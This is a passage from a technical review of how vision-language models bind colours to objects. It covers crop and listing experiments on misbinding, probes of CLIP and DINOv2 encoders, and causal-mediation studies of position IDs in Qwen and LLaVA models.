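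The table gives the percentage of answers that counted as misbinding. Positive numbers in the last column mean that the tight crop reduced misbinding.

| Model | Full image | Tight crop | Wider crop | Reduction with tight crop, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.33 | 15.21 | 18.21 | 19.13 (16.73 to 21.41) |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 21.76 | 11.19 | 11.92 | 10.56 (8.64 to 12.45) |
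| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 20.56 | 15.61 | 15.84 | 4.95 (2.89 to 6.94) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.57 | 12.72 | 11.24 | 1.85 (−0.12 to 3.69) |
| InternVL3-8B | 13.59 | 13.42 | 12.27 | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.06) |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 8.89 | 10.02 | 11.24 | −1.13 (−2.74 to 0.35) |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 7.16 | 8.97 | 9.18 | −1.81 (−3.18 to −0.23) |

Isolating the target removed more than half of LLaVA-1.5's misbindings and nearly half of MiniCPM's. It removed about an eighth of Qwen2.5-VL's and almost none of InternVL3's. Many of the errors that the benchmark counts as misbinding in Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 may therefore come from misnaming the target's own colour.

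The accuracy figures support the same conclusion. The seven models answered between 48% and 74% of these questions correctly on the full images, and between 67% and 72% on the tight crops. They apparently share a limit when only one object is left, most likely because they have trouble naming the colour itself. The human labels may also account for some of the disagreement, since people don't always agree on whether something is grey or silver.

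In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) tested colour naming on single patches that filled the image, so none of the errors can be misbinding. On 111 patches of typical colours, Qwen2.5 agreed with human names 83% of the time, the lowest score of the six models. On a fuller set of 330 patches, its agreement with two computational models of human colour naming was only 65%. The full set contains many intermediate colours, so Qwen2.5 would probably do better on everyday objects, but it evidently misnames colours often enough to produce some errors that only look like misbinding. The study didn't include LLaVA-1.5.

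The crops are an imperfect control because even a tight crop can include part of an overlapping neighbour, whose colour the model could still copy. This might partly explain why 42% of Qwen2.5-VL's errors on tight crops matched another object's colour, when evenly spread misreadings would have produced about 25%. If so, the crops overestimate misreading. The share could also be high because the colours a model confuses, such as white and grey, often occur together.

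With the crops, a model also no longer has to find the third car from the left or work out which car is to the right of the red one, so LLaVA-1.5's improvement could come partly from choosing the right object more often rather than joining its features more accurately. Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) report in *Lost in the Slots* that irrelevant parts of an image interfere with VLMs' answers even when the image encoder provides good information, so removing neighbouring objects probably accounts for some of the improvement.

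Cropping can also create new errors by removing useful context or changing the object's apparent size. Xu and colleagues show six examples in which the model gave a neighbour's colour on the full image and the right colour on both crops. Five of the six come from InternVL3, even though its overall rate hardly changed. The tight crops must have introduced about as many apparent misbindings as they removed, so the small change doesn't prove that InternVL3 rarely takes a colour from a neighbour. The same may be true of Gemini and Qwen3-VL-Plus, whose rates rose.

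A cleaner test would recolour only the neighbour and ask the same question. If changing the neighbour from white to green also changed the model's wrong answer from white to green, the wrong colour must have come from the neighbour.

### What changes when the model lists the objects first

Xu and colleagues also asked the five open models to list the objects from left to right, with their colours, before answering. This prompt leaves the neighbouring objects in view and doesn't make any colour easier to name. The results cover all four kinds of question.

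| Model | Change in accuracy, in points | Misbinding without a list, % | Misbinding with a list, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | +1.54 | 14.01 | 9.65 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | +2.17 | 18.96 | 15.50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −2.69 | 13.65 | 12.76 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | −1.64 | 18.58 | 19.83 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | −22.58 | 34.01 | 35.16 |

InternVL3 benefited most from listing the colours, although cropping the image to the target had made almost no difference to it. Misnamed colours can't easily explain the improvement, because a model that calls a silver car white will probably do the same in its list. Some of InternVL3's errors must have come from finding the object or attaching the colour to it. Many of these may have been on position questions, which the crop test left out. Once the model has listed the colours in order, it can find the red car's position by counting words.

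By contrast, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell by more than 22 points, but its misbinding rate rose by only about one point, so most of the new errors were of other kinds. The model may have had trouble following the longer instructions.

### Comparison with the human errors

People report features of other objects more often than misreading and guessing would predict. The crops provide reasonable evidence that LLaVA-1.5, MiniCPM and LLaVA-OneVision do the same, though confusion about which object the question meant could explain part of the pattern. The evidence is weak for Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, and the crops provide none for the two commercial models.

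People can also register the right features and still combine them wrongly. LLaVA-1.5 named the colour correctly on 68% of tight crops but only 48% of full images, so it often failed to report a colour it could name in isolation. This is similar to the human finding but not equivalent, because the crop is a different picture. A direct test would ask the model which colours appear in the full image, without asking where they are. If it listed them all correctly and then assigned one to the wrong car, poor colour recognition could not be the cause.

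The excess of adjacent sources resembles the human distance effect. But psychologists measured physical separation, and could vary it while holding other things constant. They also found that people swap features between objects more readily within a visual group than across groups at the same distance. InstaBind-Lite can't be used to test this because its groups come from ordinary photographs, in which distance, overlap and grouping all vary together.

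The effect of crowding has also been only partly tested. Campbell and colleagues found more errors with more objects, but not specifically more swaps. Xu and colleagues could trace the swaps, but don't give separate rates for groups of three, four, five and six. Their wider crop comes closest to the location cues in human experiments, because it points the model to the centre while leaving some neighbours visible. It reliably reduced misbinding in four of the five open models, including Qwen2.5-VL, where it worked slightly better than the tight crop. But unlike a location cue, it also enlarged the target relative to the rest of the image.

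Human evidence on similarity is mixed, but several results from models indicate that shared features cause errors. In three open models, Savietto and colleagues found more errors or lower confidence when the internal vectors for two concepts overlapped more, although their tasks were visual search and judging which colours were alike. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* reports that when Qwen2.5-VL searched among 50 letters, it gave more attention to distractors that shared the target's colour or shape than to those that shared neither. These findings are consistent with the effect of feature triplets, but none traces a wrong colour to the object it came from.

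Research on human memory suggests a more precise comparison. *A flexible Bayesian non-parametric mixture model reveals multiple dependencies of swap errors* (2025) analyses swaps with a model in which their probability can depend on both the cue feature and the reported feature. In a question about the leftmost car, position is the cue and colour is the reported feature. The adjacency figures concern only the cue. Nobody has yet used InstaBind-Lite to test whether a VLM is more likely to take a neighbour's colour when that colour resembles the target's. Such a pattern would be hard to interpret without the crops, because similar colours are also the easiest to mistake for each other.

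The little evidence available from people suggests that an object's usual colour doesn't affect illusory conjunctions. Neither study of VLMs tests this. Cars, cups and clothes come in many colours, and the flat shapes in Campbell and colleagues' pictures have no natural colour. A suitable picture would contain a purple carrot beside an orange cup. If a model called the carrot orange, it might have taken the colour from the cup or from its knowledge of carrots. Comparing its answers with those for a picture in which the cup is green would help to show which.

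## Does the image encoder record which features belong together?

If a VLM calls a red car white, the error may begin in the image encoder. If the encoder's output doesn't preserve which colour belongs to which car, the language model can't reliably match them. Cropping the picture can't show whether the encoder is at fault, because a crop changes the input to both the encoder and the language model. Researchers therefore examine the encoder's output directly, usually with a probe.

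A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a fact about a picture from a model's internal vectors, while the model stays unchanged. To test for binding, researchers might train a probe to predict the cube's colour in scenes with a cube and a sphere. If the probe does well on new scenes, the vectors contain the cube's colour in a form the probe can use.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the binding information. Huang and colleagues prove that this information cannot increase from one layer of a network to the next, so the raw pixels contain at least as much of it as any later vector. A powerful enough probe could therefore extract it from the pixels alone. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) also warns that an expressive probe's success may reflect the probe's own abilities. Success with a simple probe is more informative, but a language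 model may still not have learned to use the information that the probe extracts.

### CLIP as a bag of words

CLIP did badly on early tests of binding. In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022), it chose the right label for a single coloured shape at least 92% of the time, but was close to chance when pictures contained two shapes and some of the false labels swapped their colours. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) found that CLIP chose a correct caption over one with swapped attributes only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

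The name "bag of words" fits the two-shape scores quite well. Each picture came with five labels, so random guessing would score 20%. A system that knew only which colours and shapes were present could usually rule out the two wrong labels that weren't made by swapping, then guess among the other three and score about 33%. CLIP scored 27% on one set of combinations and 31% on another, but only 7% on a small set with two combinations.

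Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested whether matching images to captions, CLIP's training task, requires binding. They shuffled the words in the captions, or cut the images into pieces and rearranged them. Most models still matched images and captions nearly as well as before. But not every model of the period had trouble with binding, since BLIP scored 88% on the swapped attributes.

### Readable in each vector, lost in the comparison

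CLIP may fail to match a picture with the right caption because its vectors lack the binding information, or because the image and text vectors encode it in forms that don't match. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested these explanations by training linear probes, which only take weighted sums of a vector's entries, separately on image and text vectors. In computer-generated scenes with two objects, the probes identified a given object's attribute correctly 95% to 99% of the time from the image vector and at least 99% of the time from the text vector. On the same scenes, CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the attributes swapped only 50% to 58% of the time.

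Someone who knew both colours in a scene but not which object had which would be right half the time, so the roughly 12% expected from guessing among eight possible colours is too low a baseline for a probe. Koishigarina and colleagues ran a better control by training new encoders to recognise the attributes in a scene without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text. Probes on CLIP reached 96% for images, 30 points above the control, but the margin for text was narrower.

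The accuracy of the image probe also fell as the number of objects grew, from about 90% with two to about 60% with many. In a conjunction search with up to 35 objects, however, a linear classifier on CLIP's image vector could still tell more than 80% of the time whether a red sphere was present among green spheres and red cubes. Matching the same images to captions was no more accurate than chance.

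If the information is present on both sides, a simple translation between them should restore the match. Koishigarina and colleagues multiplied the text vector by a learned matrix A before comparing it with the image vector:

score = image · (A × text)

They trained only A, using captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers. Accuracy on simple coloured shapes rose from 58% to 95%, but on the photographs in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' attribute test it rose only from 63% to 69%. Retraining all of CLIP with swapped captions raised it to 71%, far below BLIP's score. Misalignment therefore explains most of the failure in simple scenes, but the evidence is much weaker for photographs.

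### Why the two encoders disagree

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, trace the disagreement to what they call the binding function, the rule by which an encoder turns the objects in a scene into a vector. They found that CLIP's vector for a two-object scene is roughly the sum of one vector for each object:

f(scene) ≈ u(red square) + u(blue circle)

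Unlike a sum of separate features, a sum of object vectors can record which features go together, provided that each contains something beyond its features. Suppose that u(red square) is r + s + e(red square), where e is whatever remains after subtracting the vectors for red and square. If the colours swap, the feature terms cancel, and the two scenes differ by:

e(red square) + e(blue circle) − e(blue square) − e(red circle)

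All the binding information is in these remainders, a fairly small part of the vector. In one set of scenes with animals, features alone explained up to 71% of the variation in CLIP's image vectors, and object vectors up to 84%. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the feature parts, probes' accuracy at identifying individual features fell from 94% to 5%, but they still identified whole objects 85% of the time. Subtracting the object parts reduced both scores to 2% or less.

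Uselis and colleagues could also edit a scene by arithmetic. They subtracted one object's vector from the scene's vector, added another object's vector and looked for the scene whose vector was closest to the result. On rendered coloured shapes, this found the intended scene almost every time when the two original objects had no feature in common, but only 38% of the time when they shared a colour or shape. The team suggests interference as the cause, which would fit the finding that VLMs describe scenes less accurately when more objects share features.

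The remainders follow no simple rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's scene vectors from a list of the colours and shapes, leaving some combinations out of the training data. If CLIP combined features systematically, a network trained on other purple things and other cubes should have predicted the vector for a purple cube. The predicted vectors contained the right features 97% of the time for images, but the right objects only 17% of the time. For text, the figures were 100% and 21%. These were the best results from networks with up to 4,096 hidden units, trained on up to 90% of the possible objects.

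Uselis and colleagues call CLIP's binding function complex, meaning that knowing how CLIP represents some combinations helps little in predicting how it represents another. The measure depends on the predictor, so a different kind of network might learn a rule that these did not, although two methods based on decision trees did no better.

A complex function would explain why matching fails. Training can align the image and text encoders on combinations that often appear in captions, but if each encoder has in effect memorised its own remainders, nothing aligns them on a new combination. Consistent with this, *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* reports that after fine-tuning on two-object scenes, CLIP scored 87% on the training combinations and 0.25% on new ones. The second score is so far below chance that CLIP must have been rating wrong labels above correct ones, probably because many of the swapped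 labels were combinations it had seen in training. Koishigarina and colleagues gave the translation matrix an easier test, since they did not examine whether it generalised to new combinations of this kind.

Single-vector models can learn a binding rule that generalises to unseen objects. Uselis and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on scenes of one or two objects, mostly given as lists of symbols rather than pictures. With 400 possible objects, the models had to see about half of them before they reliably recognised the rest. With 125,000, performance on unseen objects jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share seen in training rose from 30% to 40%. In the models that generalised, the vectors fitted a product of feature vectors, so the remainder for a new combination followed from its features. The vectors from CLIP and DINOv2 did not fit this form.

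### Which patches belong to the same object?

The failures of CLIP's single vector say little about VLMs that read patch tokens. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether patch tokens reveal which parts of a photograph belong to the same object. Their probe takes the vectors x and y for two patches and estimates:

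P(same object) = σ(xᵀWy + b)

The probe learns the matrix W and the number b, and σ converts the result into a probability. The expression multiplies entries of one vector by entries of the other, much as attention compares a query with a key. In most pairs, the two patches belong to different objects, so a probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6% of the time.

| Encoder | Training | Best accuracy, % |
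|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | Consistent output for different views of an image | 86.7 |
| DINOv2-Base | Same | 87.5 |
| DINOv2-Large | Same | 90.2 |
| DINOv2-Giant | Same | 88.8 |
| Supervised ViT-Large | Human labels for the main object | 84.2 |
| CLIP ViT-Large | Matching images with captions | 82.9 |
| MAE ViT-Large | Filling in hidden parts of an image | 76.3 |

The training method made more difference than size. Scores for the four Large encoders span almost 14 points, while those for the four sizes of DINOv2 span 3.5, and the Giant version did worse than the Large one. MAE's best score was below the 77.2% that Li and colleagues obtained with a single threshold on the distance between two patches' vectors. An encoder evidently doesn't learn to group patches just because it is a transformer.

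The grouping also changes from layer to layer. Li and colleagues made a test image with two identical red cars, a third red car of another make and a red boat. In the middle layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe could separate the cars, but in later layers it increasingly grouped them as one object. Information about each patch's position also declined in the late layers, and position is the only thing that distinguishes two identical objects. One artificial image is limited evidence, but it suggests that a VLM that uses only the last layer could miss distinctions the encoder made in earlier layers.

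To test whether the encoder uses this signal, Li and colleagues isolated the part of each patch vector that the probe relied on and shuffled those parts among the patches at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. They then retrained the final step that divides the image into regions. Average overlap with the correct regions fell from 44.1% to 39.2% for categories such as "car", and from 35.1% to 28.2% for individual objects. Shuffling also increased the error on DINOv2's own training task. In a separate test, they used the correct object outlines to give every patch of an object the same average signal. Overlap for individual objects rose to 37.0%, above the original 35.1%.

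The shuffled parts therefore mattered to the encoder, but they may have held other useful information. Li and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that binding itself improves performance. Grouping patches is also only part of feature binding. It would help a model connect the red of a car's door with the shape of its roof, but the model would still have to read the colour from the right group.

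### How much binding information survives?

Binding information, a measure from Huang and colleagues, captures feature binding more directly. For their scenes of 18 coloured shapes, they calculated the starting uncertainty about the objects, H(O), by counting the possible scenes. The uncertainty that remains once the encoder's vectors are known, H(O | Z), is harder to calculate, so they estimated it with probes.

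Each probe predicts whether one of the 64 possible objects, such as a red square, is in the picture, given the vectors and the correct answers for the objects earlier in the list. Adding up the probes' average errors in bits gives a total loss L. Since L can't be smaller than the true remaining uncertainty, the result is a minimum:

I(O; Z) ≥ H(O) − L

A better probe can raise the estimate, but not above the true value, apart from sampling error. The table shows the results for DINOv2-Large. The last column excludes anything that a list of the features would explain.

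| Input to the probe | Type of probe | Bits recovered, of 39.9 | Share of all binding information, % | Share beyond features, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary vector | Linear | 5.7 | 14.3 | 0.8 |
| Summary vector | Quadratic | 17.9 | 44.9 | 37.9 |
| Summary vector | Deep network | 19.4 | 48.5 | 42.4 |
| All patch tokens | Attention, then quadratic | 36.8 | 92.2 | 94.1 |

With the summary vector, the best probe left about 20.5 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to choosing among 1.5 million equally likely scenes. With the patch tokens, it left 3.1 bits, equivalent to choosing among about nine.

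Huang and colleagues describe the binding information in the summary vector as quadratic because a probe has to multiply pairs of entries to read it. A linear probe scores the red square by adding up the entries of the vector x with different weights. A quadratic probe computes xᵀWx + b, which also captures information carried only by pairs of entries. The deep network had about 46 times as many parameters as the quadratic probe but recovered only 1.5 more bits, so more complicated relationships between the entries seem to add little.

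The team then built each W from two reusable parts, one for the colour and one for the shape. The score for a red square became (U_red x)·(V_square x) + b, with the same U_red for every red object and the same V_square for every square. This lost only 2.4 bits. DINOv2's summary vector therefore appears to have a fairly regular structure, whereas Uselis and colleagues found no simple rule for DINOv2. An important difference is that Huang and colleagues trained their probes on every individual object and tested them on new sets of those objects, while Uselis and colleagues tested their networks on objects that were not in the training data.

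The linear probe's 0.8% also contrasts with the success of linear probes on CLIP. The number of objects probably explains more of this difference than the choice of encoder. Koishigarina and colleagues got their best results with two objects, while these scenes had 18. The claim that CLIP's image vector contains the right bindings is therefore best supported for scenes with few objects.

Huang and colleagues varied image resolution but not encoder size. Increasing CLIP's input from 224 to 336 pixels per side raised the share of binding information beyond features from 47.7% to 56.4% for coloured shapes, but only from 45.8% to 46.4% for colours in photographs. Occlusion had a clearer effect. In rendered scenes, DINOv2-Large's share fell from 58.7% to 45.0% as the camera moved lower and objects hid more of one another. These comparisons used the summary vector and an average of the patch tokens,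 so they underestimate the binding information a VLM receives from the full set of tokens.

CLIP also did better than DINOv2-Large on three of the four datasets, though it was worse at grouping patches. So an encoder's score on one kind of binding does not reliably predict its score on the other.

### Encoder errors and later errors

In a system that compares single CLIP vectors, the encoders cause most of the misbinding. The image vector loses information in crowded scenes, and the text encoder represents the remaining information differently. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) cites earlier work that also attributed some of CLIP's apparent visual limits to pooling the image into one vector and to a weak text encoder.

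Neither problem applies directly to a VLM that takes patch tokens as input. Huang and colleagues' attention probe recovered nearly all the binding information from those tokens, and when the target object was present, the probe almost always gave the most weight to a patch showing it. The probe is simpler than an ordinary attention layer, so a language model should be able to learn something similar. But the 92% figure comes from DINOv2 and from shapes that didn't overlap, and a CLIP encoder may preserve less binding information from an image of a busy street.

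A comparison using the same type of CLIP encoder also suggests that binding fails in the later stages. LLaVA-1.5 did poorly on a conjunction search in Campbell and colleagues' tests, but Koishigarina and colleagues' linear classifier did well on the same kind of search using only CLIP's summary vector. Only the classifier was trained on the task, so the comparison shows that the information was available, but not exactly where LLaVA lost it.

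Veikherman and colleagues traced evidence for an object and its correct colour, material or shape through the layers of two VLMs. They estimate that the model had encoded the necessary evidence but failed to use it in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Their conservative lower bounds are 77.5% and 61.0%, so failures to encode the evidence would account for at most 22.5% and 39.0% of errors. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites another study with a similar conclusion, in which readouts from the encoder did better on visual tasks than the full VLM.

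These percentages cover all errors about the attributes, including misread colours, so they aren't estimates for misbinding alone. Evidence of both a car and red also doesn't prove that the encoder linked the two. Still, the encoder is probably responsible for a minority of misbindings in clear pictures, and for more when objects are small, crowded or partly hidden. If a picture shows three well-separated parked cars, the patch tokens very likely contain each car's colour, so a model that gives the wrong colour has probably failed to find or use the right tokens.

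## How does the language model look up an object's features, and where does the lookup fail?

To name the colour of the leftmost car, a language model has to find the few patch tokens that show that car and take the colour from those alone. Several open VLMs seem to do this by finding the object's location and then using it to fetch the object's features. The best evidence comes from editing vectors inside a model and seeing how its answer changes.

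### Finding the place, then the features

Assouel and colleagues studied Qwen2-VL-7B on their missing-object task. Given a picture of an orange triangle on the left and a purple triangle on the right, the model might have to continue the caption "This is an image with an orange triangle and a". It has to match "orange triangle" to one of the objects, identify the other as missing from the caption, and retrieve its colour and shape.

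The model tracks objects using position IDs, which are internal vectors that mark where an object is, regardless of its colour or shape. Three groups of attention heads use these IDs. The 2025 version of the study and the longer 2026 version place the groups in slightly different layers.

| Group | What the heads do | Layers (2025) | Layers (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID retrieval heads | At the words "orange triangle", find the matching tiles and fetch their position ID | 15–17 | 12–16 |
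| ID selection heads | At the last word of the prompt, select the missing object's position ID | 18–21 | 18–19 |
| Feature retrieval heads | Use that ID to find the object's tiles and read its colour and shape | 21–27 | 20–27 |

The 2025 version calls the selection heads "position ID heads".

Assouel and colleagues first saw that the model has an object's location before its features by comparing the model's vectors at the last word of the prompt. Around layer 19, two of these vectors were similar if the missing objects were in the same place, even when the objects looked different. From about layer 23, the vectors were similar if the objects had the same colour and shape, even when they were in different places.

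The feature retrieval step uses ordinary attention. If the query contains the position ID for "right", and each tile's key contains the ID for its own place, the tiles on the right receive most of the attention weight. Their values encode the colour purple, which is then passed to the text token. The query doesn't have to resemble purple. This is the location-tagged code from the theories of binding, with a separate set of attention heads to read it.

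### How causal mediation identifies the heads

An attention head might contain a location without the model using it. Causal mediation analysis tests whether the model uses it by running the model on two inputs, copying one head's output from the second run into the first, and checking whether the answer changes as predicted.

To find the selection heads, Assouel and colleagues used a second picture with the two triangles swapped. The caption stayed the same, so the missing object was still the purple triangle, but it was now on the left. If a head at the last word supplies a location, copying its output from the second run into the first should direct the model to the orange triangle on the left and shift its answer towards "orange". If the head supplies a colour, the copy should change nothing, because the right answer is purple in both runs.

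The causal mediation score measures the size of that shift:

s = (M(c\*)[a\*] − M(c\*)[a]) − (M(c)[a\*] − M(c)[a])

Here M(c)[a] is the logit, or raw score, that the model gives to answer a in the original run c. The run with the copied output is c\*, and a\* is the answer that the copy should produce. Suppose the logits are 12 for purple and 7 for orange in the original run, and 9 for purple and 10 for orange after the copy. Orange goes from 5 points behind to 1 point ahead, so s is 6. If the copy had only reduced the deficit to 3 points, s would be 2 and the model would still answer "purple", so a head can have a positive score without being able to change the answer by itself.

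The test for feature retrieval heads used a second picture in which, for example, a pink triangle replaced the purple one. The triangle's location was the same in both pictures, so only a head that supplies features should shift the answer to "pink". For ID retrieval heads, the team used the swapped picture again but copied the heads' outputs at the words "orange triangle" instead of at the last word. This should make the model fetch the wrong location for the orange triangle, treat the purple one as already described, and name the orange one again.

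These heads also matter for other tasks. Assouel and colleagues ranked the 2,560 heads of Qwen2.5-VL-32B by their scores and had the model list and count coloured shapes. Its accuracy fell to zero when they switched off the top 250 heads, but stayed close to 70% when they switched off the bottom 500. Switching off the top tenth of the heads could damage more than binding, so the result doesn't show that the loss of binding alone caused the drop. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) also reports that a small subset of heads is causally responsible for connecting descriptions to image regions.

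### Moving the label without moving the colour

The most direct test of position IDs changes where the model thinks an object is and leaves its colour alone. Assouel and colleagues showed Qwen2-VL four objects in a two-by-two grid, each with its own colour and shape, and asked for the colour of one shape. They measured the average difference between the keys of tiles at two locations, A and B:

D = average(key at B − key at A)

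Colours and shapes varied across the images, so they should largely cancel out of this average and leave the difference in location. The team then swapped the two objects' location labels by adding D to the keys of the object at A and subtracting it from the keys of the object at B. They did not change the values, which supply the colours.

If the circle was at A and the square at B, the model now tended to give the square's colour when asked about the circle. Applying the swap from layer 21 onwards, where the feature retrieval heads are, worked in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on the pair of locations. Applying it only to earlier layers, or to every layer at once, worked far less well.

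In this artificial misbinding, every colour is still present and attached to the right tiles, but the model reads from the wrong tiles. A VLM can therefore produce the typical error without losing any information about the picture, and incorrect location labels are enough to cause it. This doesn't show that natural errors arise in the same way.

In the 2026 version, Assouel and colleagues extended the work to seven models from the Qwen and LLaVA families. A similar key swap was highly effective in all six models they report it for. They edited the keys before the model applied its built-in position codes, so the model must have learned to add the position IDs itself. In realistic computer-generated scenes with two coloured animals, editing the position IDs redirected the model to the chosen animal in more than 79% of cases, for every model and every group of heads. The team selected the best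 settings after trying many edit strengths and numbers of heads, so these results probably overstate how well a fixed edit would work.

Position IDs also seem to have an order. When Qwen2-VL listed four objects in a regular grid, it always went from left to right along the top row and then along the bottom. Giving another object the first object's position ID always changed which object the model named first. The order was less consistent for irregular arrangements. In the Qwen models, the IDs mostly represent an object's position relative to the others, rather than its position in the picture. An object in the centre of the image had a different ID when it was the top-left member of a group of four than when it was the bottom-right member. The preference for relative position was weaker in the LLaVA models.

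### Where the locations come from

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* that both the image encoder and the language model can supply position IDs. They showed five models pictures of three objects in a row or column and asked, for example, what colour the square to the left of the green square was.

The team first confirmed that the model finds the object's location before its colour. They took the whole vector at the last word of the prompt from a run with different colours and a different direction in the question, and copied it into the original run. In Qwen2-VL-7B, copying it at layers 0 to 19 had no effect. At layers 20 to 22, the model gave the colour of the object in the original picture that was in the same place as the other run's answer. From layer 23, it gave the other run's colour, which might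 not be in the original picture. All five models showed the same three phases.

Cui and colleagues then trained linear probes on the object tokens, taken just after the encoder and projection. The probes identified each object as first, second or third in the row almost perfectly. When the team applied them to the rest of the image, they found that the encoder had also stored each object's position in the strips of background tokens above and below it.

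The language model uses these strips. Suppose the squares are red, green and blue from left to right. Cui and colleagues replaced the left strip with one from another picture in which the red square was on the right, and replaced the right strip with one in which the blue square was on the left. The colours stayed in their places, but the encoder's location information was reversed. When asked for the colour to the left of the green square, the model changed its answer from red to blue. It used the location the encoder had stored in the tokens, not the tokens' places in the sequence. Replacing only the squares' tokens, without the background tokens, didn't reliably change the answer.

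To see what the language model could do by itself, the team removed the encoder's layout. They replaced each square with one of the same colour from a picture where it stood alone in the middle, and took the background from an empty picture. Accuracy fell but usually stayed above the 33% expected from guessing.

| Model | Squares, normal | Squares, layout removed | Everyday objects, normal | Everyday objects, layout removed |
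|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100% | 60% | 100% | 43% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100% | 62% | 96% | 19% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98% | 57% | 99% | 54% |
| Pixtral-12B | 55% | 41% | 63% | 42% |

In this condition, swapping only the object tokens at layers 11 to 20 did change Qwen2-VL-7B's answer. The language model had apparently built its own location labels on those tokens, presumably from their order in the sequence. These labels represent only relative position, while the encoder's also include absolute position. Cui and colleagues therefore describe the encoder as the main source of location labels and the language model as a backup.

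Pixtral is an exception. Exchanging strips changed its answers only at layers 8 to 17, the same layers in which it builds its own labels, so it seems to get little from the encoder. It was also by far the least accurate model on the unaltered pictures of squares and everyday objects. Its dependence on its own backup labels might explain the low accuracy, but Pixtral is the only such model here, so the cause could be something else.

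The strip result seems to conflict with the finding that position IDs sit in an object's own tiles, but the two experiments used different edits and different questions. Assouel and colleagues changed only the keys, in late layers, and identified the object by its shape in their questions. Cui and colleagues replaced entire tokens and identified the object by its location relative to another. The background may help the model work out which location the question refers to, while the object's own tiles may matter most when the model reads the colour. Neither team tried the other's edit on its own questions, so this explanation is untested.

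### Strengthening the layout signal

If weak location information causes errors, strengthening it should correct some of them. Cui and colleagues added the probes' location directions to every image token, without giving the model any object's location. They tested this on photographs, with questions such as whether a dog was to the left or right of a newspaper. They counted an answer as correct only if the model still gave it when the two options were swapped.

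When the strength of the edit was set to whatever worked best for each question, the edit corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors and 40.2% of Gemma-3-4B's, compared with 13.1% and 9.6% for adding random directions. The best strength for each question can't be known in advance, however. With one strength for all questions, the edit corrected 42.6% and 26.8%. When the strength was chosen on one set of errors and tested on another, the edit corrected 32% to 38% for Qwen and 22% to 29% for Gemma, in samples of only 21 to 41 errors.

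Directions learned from side-by-side objects also corrected a third of Qwen's errors about objects placed one above the other, almost as many as directions learned from vertical pairs did. The model may partly represent both arrangements as "first" and "second", which would fit the ordered position IDs.

These questions were all about where things are. The edit might also help a model attach the right colour to a car, since that requires finding the car, but Cui and colleagues didn't test it on misbound colours. The stronger models also made few errors to correct. Qwen2-VL-7B already answered 96% of its questions about the photographs correctly, and Qwen3-VL-8B 99%.

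### How shared features blur the location

The missing-object task gives better evidence about errors in binding colour to shape. Qwen2-VL made more errors on Assouel and colleagues' grids with shared features than on their grids of distinct objects. Its vectors also represented location less clearly in the shared-feature grids, both at the words describing each object and at the last word of the prompt. The lookup therefore seems to go wrong before the model starts to read the target's features.

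A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose that an ID retrieval head looking for a red square adds 3 to an object's attention score for each feature the object shares with the description. In a grid of nine objects that share no features, the red square scores 6 and the others score 0, so the red square receives 98% of the attention weight after the softmax. In a grid that combines three colours with three shapes, four other objects are either red or square and score 3 each. The red square's share falls to 83%, and nearly all the rest goes to those four. The head then retrieves a mixture of locations, mostly the red square's but partly those of the other four objects.

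To test whether blurred locations cause errors, Assouel and colleagues replaced them with clearer ones. They averaged the model's vectors for each location over grids of objects with distinct features. Then, while the model processed a grid of objects with shared features, they inserted the average for the missing object's location. They replaced the whole vector at layer 18 in Qwen2-VL, but only the outputs of the ID selection heads in the other models. The last column, calculated from their results, gives the share of the accuracy gap that the replacement closed.

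| Model | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, location replaced | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 9 objects | 99% | 89% | 94% | 50% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 16 objects | 79% | 59% | 70% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |

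Faulty locations are therefore a cause of these errors. But the replacement gives the model the location of the right answer, so it would help whether the original location was blurred or was a clear location for the wrong object. A model could choose the wrong object because it had lost track of which ones the caption had already mentioned, for example. That would be easy in a caption that uses "red" two or three times, and it might happen even with a written list and no picture.

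The remaining gap may come from the feature retrieval step, where the model can still read from the wrong tiles. The replacement may also have been imperfect. Assouel and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-1.5-7B gained least because its locations weren't very precise even in grids with distinct features. In their 2025 version, they acknowledge that it is unclear why shared features degrade the position IDs.

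Many of these errors may be wrong-target errors, in which the model selects the wrong object but reads that object's features correctly, rather than misbindings. The replacement corrects the choice of location, so it mostly helps with wrong-target errors. Donk similarly explained apparent illusory conjunctions in people, but in a model, researchers can in principle test this explanation by reading the selected location before the model retrieves the colour.

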